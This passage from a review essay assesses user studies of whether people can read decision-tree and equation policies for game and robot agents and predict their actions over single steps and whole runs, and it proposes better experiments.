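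Qian and Zhao fitted the tree to only 36 examples. They took states from 1,000 games and used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among members of a team, to calculate how much each feature had contributed to the network's choice. They sorted the results into nine clusters, one for each action in the game. For each of the 36 pairs of clusters, they found the state most nearly the same distance from both centres and recorded what the network did there. These border states are meant to show where one action gives way to another.

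One of their worked examples is a state with 8493.874 for Feature 12, 530.958 for Feature 4 and 5753.206 for Feature 2. A reader traces it through the tree like this:

1. Is Feature 12 at most 14173.283? Yes, so go left.
2. Is Feature 4 at most 2304.729? Yes, so go left.
3. Is Feature 2 at most 6694.608? Yes, so go left and reach a leaf.

The leaf gives action 7.

Apart from the longer numbers, these comparisons are no harder than the ones in the docking tree. But the reader learns nothing about the game, because Feature 12 might reflect the distance to a ghost, the number of pellets left or some mixture with no name. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this limitation. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing food or running away.

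Participants can't answer from general knowledge of the game because the inputs are unnamed, but they can narrow their guesses to four of the nine actions. The equations Qian and Zhao fitted to the same 36 examples cover only actions 5 to 8, which means the network chose only those four actions in those states and the tree can output no others. Someone who looks at the leaves before guessing has at least a 25% chance of being right, compared with 11% for someone who picks from all nine.

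Participants answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao measured accuracy and response time but give no figure for either in the main text. They conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding of the agent. The design can't support that conclusion, whatever the scores were, because there was no control group without the tree.

### The ReShap study and its mismatched questions

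In a follow-up paper, *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) described a study of the same design with 50 participants. They built the tree from every state in their recordings of the network, rather than from 36 border states as before. One leaf of the new Ms. Pac-Man tree covers 76,141 recorded states, and the network chose action 7 in 99.7% of them.

In the worked example for the new tree, Feature 13 is 6.81, above the first threshold of 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, below its threshold of 1.97, and Feature 11 is 11.71, below its threshold of 20.08, so the reader goes left both times and arrives at action 7.

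The appendix lists the four questions participants answered and states that they were based on this tree. The last column of the table shows where each question leads in the 2025 tree.

| Question | Feature 12 | Feature 4 | Feature 2 | In the 2025 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15111.683 | 2007.798 | 6909.615 | Right at the first comparison |
| 2 | 6892.513 | 765.015 | 6187.522 | Left three times, to action 7 |
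| 3 | 24553.357 | 1093.875 | 4254.228 | Right at the first comparison |
| 4 | 21856.025 | 0.000 | 8804.404 | Right at the first comparison |

The participants probably read the 2025 tree. Nobody could have answered the questions with the new tree, because its readers need a value for Feature 13 straight away and none of the questions gives one. The questions give values for the three features on the path traced through the 2025 tree, and most of the values are in the thousands, like that tree's thresholds. If the participants read the 2025 tree, the study is about a tree fitted to 36 examples, and it provides no evidence on whether people can read the new method's trees.

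Qian and colleagues chart the answers, response times and trust ratings, along with participants' education and experience of reinforcement learning, but they don't report overall accuracy or average time in the text. Their conclusion that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust" therefore depends on charts that probably describe a different tree.

Even a study with the right questions would have had a problem, because Qian and colleagues print their trees only to depth three, to keep them legible, but measured fidelity and game scores with the full trees. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves. Cutting off the lower branches does little harm at the leaf in the worked example, where action 7 is nearly always right, but the printed tree would give the wrong action more often at a leaf where the network's choices vary more. Evidence that people can read the short trees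 and that the full trees play well doesn't establish that any one tree is both readable and good at the game.

Someone can also predict the tree's action correctly and be wrong about the network's. Qian and colleagues distilled networks for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, into decision trees, and one tree matched its network's action in 78% of states. Someone who traced that tree perfectly would be wrong about the network in the other 22%.

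Some policies are so simple that a perfect prediction score is uninformative. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single leaf that anyone can predict. A study that reports high accuracy should therefore also report how often the policy's action changes.

### What four questions about one tree can measure

A study with four questions about one tree can show whether a group of people can follow that tree. If 27 out of 30 people answered a question correctly, the 95% interval for the true accuracy would be about 74% to 97%. With 45 out of 50, it would be about 79% to 96%. Recruiting more people makes the estimate for each of the four questions more precise, but it doesn't show how well people would answer other questions.

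The design can't show which structural features make a tree hard to read. Everyone saw the same number of leaves, the same tree depth and the same layout, so none of these could explain a difference in scores. The depth of the leaf each question led to may have varied, but so did other things. If Question 1 took people the longest, its leaf might be deeper than the others, but there could be other reasons. Its value for Feature 12 (15111.683) is fairly close to the threshold (14173.283), which could make people check twice, and people may have needed practice if they saw it first. Piltaver and colleagues used 30 classification questions about trees of different sizes to separate effects like these.

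A modest extension would be more informative. The same 50 people could each read four trees, combining few or many leaves with shallow or deep paths, and answer five questions about each tree. The researchers would then have 1,000 answers, though not all independent, and could estimate the effects of size and question depth separately.

LunarLander would be a good way to test whether meaningful inputs help, because its inputs are physical quantities such as height, speed and angle. In one of the printed trees, the lander fires its main engine if its vertical speed is at most −0.05, its rotation speed is at most 0.02 and its vertical speed is at most −0.1. The path takes three comparisons, as in Ms. Pac-Man, but here the reader can see that the lander is falling and needs to slow down. Half of the participants could read this tree as printed, and half could read a copy with the input names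 replaced by "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on. Some of the cases should have surprising answers, as in any test of meaningful names.

### Computing time in place of readers

Qian and Zhao credit their prediction task to Kohler and colleagues, and so do Qian and colleagues. The work by Kohler and colleagues had no participants, so it provided the general idea that a person should be able to work out the action from the state, but no tested instructions or questions and no human scores for comparison.

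Kohler and colleagues used computing time and file size as stand-ins for human effort because user studies are expensive. Software libraries can hide a policy's size behind a single command and do many calculations at once, so the researchers rewrote the policies as step-by-step Python, a process they call unfolding. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got nearly the same values even when their sizes were very different, which contradicted earlier evidence that people find larger trees harder to interpret.

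One of their examples is a policy for MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. From the position p and velocity v, the program calculates a score for each action:

push left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

push right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

It then chooses the highest score. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are −0.526, −0.076 and 0.600, so the car pushes right. A person must do six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. That could take a minute or two on paper, whereas 14 comparisons in a tree might take half a minute. The two jobs are much more alike for a computer, which is the same weakness as in counting operations.

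Kohler and colleagues offer some evidence that their measures are reasonable. Trees took less computing time than networks, which agrees with earlier user studies of classifiers, but this is a weak test because almost any sensible measure would rank a small tree ahead of a network. The small files of some networks fit Lipton's view of compact networks, but Lipton supported that view with an argument rather than an experiment. Kohler and colleagues also found that when networks scored worse on their measures, software needed more time to prove that the networks never take certain actions in certain states. This helps in choosing a policy to verify, but it doesn't show whether people can predict what the policy will do.

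Confirming the measures would require people to read the same policies. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000, including trees with size limits from 4 to 128 nodes. A researcher could choose 30 whose computing times vary widely, ask people to predict each policy's action in ten states, and compare the median time people take on each policy with the computer's time.

Computing time should track the time people take, both within each type of policy and between types. Designers could use computing time to choose between trees if a tree that takes the computer twice as long also takes people about twice as long. If it only separates trees from equations, it helps designers little, since they can see that difference without measuring anything. Testing file size would need a task that involves the whole policy, such as listing every situation in which the docking robot turns left.

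Neither Ms. Pac-Man study could provide this evidence, because each used only one tree. Computing time and file size therefore did not vary, so they could not be compared with differences in how long people took.

### Predicting the next move from an explanation

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, didn't show people a distilled tree but gave them explanations based on one. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, a medic treated victims and an engineer cleared rubble. Each agent could follow one of several strategies. For example, the engineer might clear rubble as soon as it came across any, or explore every room first. Participants weren't told which strategy an agent was using.

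To explain a move, Zhang and colleagues traced the agent's current state through the tree and gave that path and a description of the mission to a language model, which wrote an explanation in ordinary language. For example, if rubble is in view but the path only tests whether rooms have been explored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now.

Twenty-nine university students watched part of a mission, predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation was either the language model's prose based on the tree path, prose based on samples of the agent's states and actions, a template version of the tree path, or text by a human expert. The table shows how much the language model's path-based prose improved people's odds of a correct prediction compared with three of the alternatives. The intervals were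 calculated from the published standard errors.

| Alternative | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 1.5 to 10.9 |
| Prose based on samples of behaviour | 14.2 | 6.0 to 33.3 |
| Tree path as template text | 18.1 | 5.4 to 60.8 |

An odds ratio of 4 would raise someone's chance of being right from 50% to 80%. Predictions after the path-based prose and after the expert's text did not differ significantly, but the study had too few participants to show that the two were equally good.

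The path-based prose had a bigger advantage over the template text and the sample-based prose than over no explanation. Taken at face value, this means that those two kinds of explanation made people's predictions worse. But the intervals are wide, and ratios from different comparisons can't always be combined reliably, so the harm could be much smaller than it appears.

For the sample-based prose, a plausible reason is that GPT-4 got the agent's strategy wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations of moves that fitted more than one strategy. When the agent was exploring, the path-based explanations were right about the strategy in 90% of 20 cases. The sample-based ones were right in none, because GPT-4 assumed that the agent would clear rubble and rescue victims straight away. A reader who believed that would predict the wrong move. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and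 a newer model might make better use of the samples.

The template text lists the conditions that led to the current action, but participants had to predict the next one. If the engineer moves east because a room is unexplored, that condition may no longer hold once the engineer arrives. Prose that names the strategy is still useful at the next step. The task also wasn't forward simulation, because participants never had the whole tree and so couldn't trace the new state through it.

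People's preferences again differed from their performance. They had no significant preference between the path-based and sample-based prose, although they predicted far worse with the sample-based prose. They preferred the expert's text to the path-based prose, although they did not predict significantly better with it. In interviews, some people said they had liked explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy, because the explanations could have been right for another agent.

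Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements in the explanations, and concluded that people can't reliably detect them. The evidence for this is weak. The odds ratio between real errors and marked ones was 1.6, with an interval from about 0.3 to 10.3, so people may have been unable to spot errors or quite good at it.

*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) found a similar difference between preference and performance. The study used decision trees, programs and text to explain a self-driving car's behavior on a highway. People rated the language explanations as more usable but understood the car's decisions better with a decision tree. Their computer science experience also affected how useful they found an explanation.

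The tree's success with the driving agent is consistent with the poor results for template text in the rescue study. A reader with the whole tree can start again from the top when the traffic changes, whereas a single path covers only the situation that produced it.

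## From one decision to a sequence of decisions

Designers who want a readable policy mostly have to rely on user studies of classifiers. This is reasonable when someone must predict one action from a visible state, but riskier when they must predict a whole run.

### The case for transfer

Suppose an experimenter shows a reader the docking tree and one set of readings, then asks what the robot does. The reader works through the tree's comparisons in order, just as they would when using a decision tree to classify an animal. A classifier maps inputs to classes and a policy maps states to actions, but the reader can answer without knowing which one the tree represents.

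Findings about the path to a single output should therefore carry over. People should take longer to reach deeper leaves and make errors when "not" applies to a group of conditions, while branches that the state never enters should add little difficulty. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, expect trees to help with counterfactual questions, because a person can run an altered state through the tree and see whether the action changes.

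The argument supports the direction of these effects better than their size. The 97.6% accuracy in the animal survey came from computing students and specialists who looked up mostly yes-or-no facts with no deadline, and control tasks often involve harder conditions.

### Where control makes reading harder

Controllers mostly compare numbers with thresholds. In the study by Slack and colleagues, members of the public who did this with deeper trees got 77% right. A controller also spends time close to its thresholds, because its own actions take it there. The docking robot drives forward until an obstacle is 0.5 m away, so readings like 0.52 and 0.49 come up before every turn. Someone who judges the distance from a video will often put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

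Negative numbers can also mislead readers. In one example from Qian and colleagues, a lander has a vertical speed of −0.580 and the tree tests whether this is at most −0.05. The condition is true, but a reader who ignores the minus signs will judge it false and take the wrong branch.

Unfamiliar inputs may not slow the comparisons, but they make mistakes harder to notice. If a reader misreads a sign and concludes that a fast-falling lander does nothing, the answer looks odd and they may check it. They get no such warning when they take the wrong branch at an input labelled "Feature 12".

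Time is a bigger obstacle. People took 17.8 seconds on average to classify an animal, and a robot that acts once a second would have taken 17 more actions by then. Tracing is therefore practical for checking a policy before use or reviewing a recording, but someone standing next to a moving robot has to rely on what they remember.

The case for applying the classifier results to policies is even weaker when the policy has memory. Unless the experimenter shows the stored values, such as the docking robot's `charging` flag, the reader has to work them out from earlier readings. Participants in the classifier experiments never had to do this.

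There is some evidence that people find this confusing. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), which discusses home automation rules such as "if the door opens, turn on the light", cites a finding by Huang and Cakmak that users often confuse momentary events with lasting states. For the robot, that would mean confusing "when the battery falls to 20%" with "while the battery is at or below 20%". *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a way to test whether people notice a change of mode. A simulated car drives normally until a trigger event, then switches to another policy, such as one that tries to hit other cars, and participants must identify the trigger. They explore the car's behaviour instead of reading its policy, but the same task would work with a printed program.

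### The tree does not give the next state

A run alternates between two steps:

aₜ = π(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The policy π gives the action aₜ in state sₜ, and T gives the state that follows. The tree represents π but not T. If the obstacle is 0.7 m away, the reader can see from the tree that the robot will go forward, but to predict the next action they also need to know how far it moves. If it moves 0.15 m at a time, it will go forward twice, to 0.55 m and then 0.40 m from the obstacle, and then turn. What is in front of it after the turn depends on the layout of the room.

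MountainCar shows how much work T can involve. Kohler and colleagues wrote out every multiplication in the car's policy, but their program still leaves the car's movement to a single call to the simulator. In the standard simulator, a push to the right changes the velocity v and position p like this:

new v = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 × cos(3p)

new p = p + new v

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the policy pushes right, and the car moves to p = −0.479 with v = 0.0208. The reader has to compute a cosine to find this new state, then work through the policy's arithmetic again to predict the next action. In Ms. Pac-Man the ghosts move too, so even someone who predicts every action correctly from the current screen can't be sure what the next screen will look like.

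A study of runs therefore has to specify what information readers get. The experimenter can show the true state at every step, explain how the state changes, or show only the starting state and let readers work out the rest by intuition. With the last option, scores depend on how well people understand the physics as well as how well they read the tree.

### How errors add up

If a reader gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ.

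| Accuracy per step | 10 correct steps | 50 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 97.6% | 78% | 30% |
| 77% | 7% | Less than 0.001% |

At the accuracy of the animal survey, a reader would therefore make at least one mistake in most 50-step runs.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Piltaver and colleagues attributed the mistakes in their classification task to random slips because harder questions did not produce more of them, which suggests independence between questions. But students made three times as many errors as experts, so some people were more error-prone than others. If half of the readers are right 99% of the time and the other half 96.2%, the average is still 97.6%, but the share of perfect 50-step runs rises from 30% to 37%. In the extreme case, one reader in ten makes all the mistakes and the other nine produce perfect runs of any length.

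Errors can also cluster within a run. A reader who reverses the 0.5 m comparison will be wrong at nearly every step on open floor, while one who understands it will probably keep getting it right. This clustering produces more perfect runs and more very bad runs than the formula predicts. Fatigue could make perfect runs less common, since 50 steps at 17.8 seconds each take about 15 minutes.

A mistake does more damage if the reader also has to work out each new state. Someone who predicts a left turn when the robot turns right will start the next step from the wrong state, and can then trace the tree perfectly and still give wrong answers. Trees trained by behaviour cloning drift away from the networks they imitate in a similar way. Some mistakes matter less; a reader who loses track of one forward step will expect the turn slightly late, but may still predict the right final corner. Printing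 the true state at each step stops errors from spreading, so scores from studies that do this aren't comparable with scores from studies where readers track the state themselves.

### Common states and rare ones

Question depth for a policy depends on which states it visits. Suppose the docking robot docks in 1% of steps, goes forward in 90% and turns in 9%. The average depth that a reader has to reach is

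0.01 × 1 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 = 2.08

This average path length is a fair guide to how long a typical recording takes to trace, but a poor guide to safety. If a designer moved every turn to depth 10, the average would rise only to 2.71, yet readers would struggle to predict what the robot does near an obstacle. Random sampling of test questions has the same weakness, since a sample of 100 independently chosen steps has a 37% chance of containing no docking decision.

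Reporting accuracy separately for each leaf would avoid this. Another option is to weight mistakes by their consequences, as the weighted version of DAgger does. Suppose a wrong prediction near an obstacle matters 20 times as much as one on open floor, and a wrong prediction about docking 100 times as much. Turning then makes up about half of the total weight, and going forward about a quarter. The figures 20 and 100 are judgements, but so is leaving out weights, since that treats every mistake as equally important.

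Long stretches of one action cause a different problem, which is that simple guessing rules can score highly. Imagine a 100-step recording in which the robot goes forward 45 times, turns left 4 times, goes forward another 45 times, turns right 5 times and docks once. Always answering "go forward" scores 90%. Repeating the previous action is right in 95 of the 99 steps after the first, or 96%. A reader who scores 97.6% has closed only about 40% of the gap between that second baseline and a perfect score. Real policies can be even more repetitive, like the Ms. Pac-Man network that never changed its action.

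The informative moments in the docking recording are the four changes of action. *AutoPreview* (2021) measured predictions of such changes by the gap between when participants expected an autopilot to change lanes and when it did. Participants who had tried a stand-in for the autopilot in simulation made smaller errors than a comparison group. For a robot that mostly drives straight ahead, an average timing error of half a second is more useful to know than an accuracy of 97%.

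### Agreement at each step and success over a run

A copy that chooses the same action as the original policy more often won't necessarily get a more similar result. Qian and colleagues copied a network that plays LunarLander into a decision tree and a logistic regression, then used each copy to fly the lander.

| Copy | Same action as the network | Reward, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
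| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree agreed with the network more often but earned less than half of its reward, while the equation earned nearly twice as much as the network. Several things could explain this. A wrong action just before landing may cause a crash, while one high above the ground may be harmless. Each copy also steers the lander into different states, where it may agree with the network more or less often. And Qian and colleagues describe this network as one of their weaker ones, so departing from it could be an improvement.

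A third copy, based on linear regression, earned −1,471% of the network's reward. When the same type of copy failed with a stronger network, Qian and colleagues attributed the failure to errors that built up at each step until the lander crashed.

The comparison between the tree and the logistic regression involves one network, and percentages of reward can exaggerate differences. An extra 20 points doubles a score of 20 but adds only 10% to a score of 200. The result supports only the conclusion that agreement in individual states does not determine what happens over an episode. It isn't evidence that lower agreement is better, or that people would find the equation easier to read.

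The same caution applies to people's predictions. One reader might wrongly expect the docking robot to pause at 20 points on open floor, and another might make only one mistake, expecting it to drive past its charger. The second reader scores higher but thinks the robot will run out of power.

### Changing an input and changing the past

A reader can answer "Would the robot still turn right if its battery were at 15%?" by going through the tree once more. "Where would the robot be now if it had turned left ten steps ago?" is much harder, because the reader has to change one action, work out the state it leads to, and then follow the policy for nine more steps. An error in any of those states can make the answer wrong. Evidence that people can answer the first question is therefore weak evidence that they can answer the second.

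Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when people imagine a robot acting differently, they are more likely to imagine one with different priorities than one that changes a single action. Their example is a delivery robot that prefers to avoid mud. A standard algorithm changes one of the robot's actions and then returns to its normal policy, which can produce a path that avoids the mud on one side and then drives through it. People may instead imagine a robot that always avoids mud. If Lee and colleagues are right, a question about a past action needs to state that the robot follows its usual policy afterwards.

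*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports two studies, with 115 and 49 participants, that showed people the results of alternative actions instead of asking them to work those results out. Participants judged which of two rewards the agent valued more. Their answers are evidence about how well people understand the agent's priorities, but not about whether they can work out how a run would unfold if an action were changed.

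### Studies of runs and later outcomes

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) comes closest to testing whether people can read a policy and predict a run. It gives a full account of a driving experiment in which 231 people each watched four eight-second clips of a car on a highway and chose what it would do next from five options. The options described several actions or their result, such as keeping the same speed and hitting the car in front. Participants then answered again while looking at the car's policy, shown as a depth-three tree, a program or one of two prose versions.

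People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the tidier prose, and 1.1 more than people with the basic prose. All four formats described the same policy, so this is good evidence that format can affect how well people predict a few moves ahead. But like the Ms. Pac-Man studies, this study used only one policy, so it can't show how a policy's depth or size affects predictions.

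In other studies, participants predict longer runs without being shown the policy. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had 39 people watch two simulated robots and then draw each robot's full route through new grids. One robot delivered packages, and the other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Participants had to infer the robots' rewards and penalties from their routes. If a robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the penalty for mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If it drives through mud to avoid a four-step detour, the penalty for mud is at most that of four steps.

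Narayan scored the routes in two ways. The all-or-nothing score counted only the best possible route as correct. The other, regret, was the reward for the best route minus the reward for the route the person drew, so a nearly optimal route had low regret. In the first test, people did better with the delivery robot on both measures. When 30 of them returned a day or so later, the difference was still significant for regret (p = 0.007) but not for the all-or-nothing score (p = 0.20), so a study that used only the all-or-nothing score could have missed it.

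Neither asking people to explain their reasoning nor having them correct wrong routes significantly affected performance, but each group had 12 to 14 people, so the study could have detected only large effects.

Knowing an agent's next action may reveal very little about its goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of Ms. Pac-Man to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive or lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people which goal an agent was pursuing. People who read a description of its next action were right 28.7% of the time, barely better than guessing (25%), and those who felt more confident were less accurate. People who saw a video of what the agent had done from a similar position in training were right 53.0% of the time. Some gap is expected because a video contains far more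 information than one action, but the low score suggests that studies testing only the next move may not show whether people understand what an agent is trying to do.

A team's behaviour can be harder to predict than one agent's. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They did better with a summary designed to show the coordination than with a separate diagram of each agent's policy. Reading each policy on its own may not be enough when the agents depend on one another.

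*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could tell if a set of written constraints guaranteed success. The constraints used temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always avoid this square" or "reach the flag within ten steps". Sixty-two people judged whether each set was valid, meaning that every plan that met the constraints would win a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants often accepted constraints that allowed a loss. Presenting the constraints as a tree or as indented text made no significant difference.

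This task is harder than following a policy, because constraints allow many plans while a policy picks one action at a time. But an engineer who wants to know whether a robot can ever get stuck faces a similar problem, since the answer depends on every possible starting state. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none had tested the claim with people.

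### A study that would test transfer

A direct test would give people the same trees for single decisions and for sequences of decisions. For example, a tree could take three numbers, x, y and c, and output north, south, east or west. One group learns that a warehouse uses the tree to send parcels to four bays, with the three numbers printed on each parcel's label. Another group learns that a cart uses it to move around a grid, where x and y are the cart's position and c is its charge. The cart moves one square at a time and loses one unit of charge per move, so participants can work out the next state with simple arithmetic.

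| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Parcels with every label shown; cart with every state shown; cart with only the first state shown; cart with every state shown but no tree |
| Question depth | 2 or 6 |
| Number of leaves | 8 or 24 |
| Prediction horizon | 1, 4 or 8 outputs |

Each person would see one presentation and answer two questions, with different trees, for every combination of the other factors. That makes 24 questions and 104 outputs, which would take about half an hour at the speed of the animal survey. For the longer horizons, the parcel group would get a batch of 4 or 8 parcels with the same numbers as the cart's successive states. The researchers should draw the trees from a large pool, so that the results don't depend on a quirk in one tree, and vary the order of the questions with a Latin square, as Piltaver and colleagues did.

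The test cases should make the four outputs equally common, so that always giving the same answer scores 25%. In the longer runs, the output should change at least half of the time, so that repeating the previous output scores at most 50%. The group without a tree would show how well people can guess from the states alone.

The main comparison is between parcels and the cart with every state shown. To claim that the two tasks are equivalent, the researchers need to rule out a meaningful difference, for example 5 percentage points in either direction. If the true difference is zero, the number of people needed in each group is about

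n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ² / 5²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's accuracy scores, in percentage points. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, and 1.28 gives an 80% chance of demonstrating it. With σ = 15, the study needs about 155 people per group, or 620 in total, fewer than Slack and colleagues recruited. A pilot study should replace the assumed 15 with a measured value. The researchers should also compare how much extra time the deeper leaves take in each group, because accuracy may be close to the maximum.

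The data could also be used to test whether errors at different steps are independent. If readers who are shown every state get 97.6% of individual steps right, independent errors would give perfect eight-step runs 82% of the time. A much higher share of perfect runs would mean that errors cluster in certain people or trees.

If deeper leaves slow people down equally with parcels and with the cart, designers can apply the classifier results on question depth to predicting single actions. The group that sees only the cart's first state would show whether those results also hold for predicting whole runs. If that group's accuracy drops much more at depth 6 than the accuracy of people who see every state, shallow paths matter more for predicting where a robot will end up than the classifier studies suggest.
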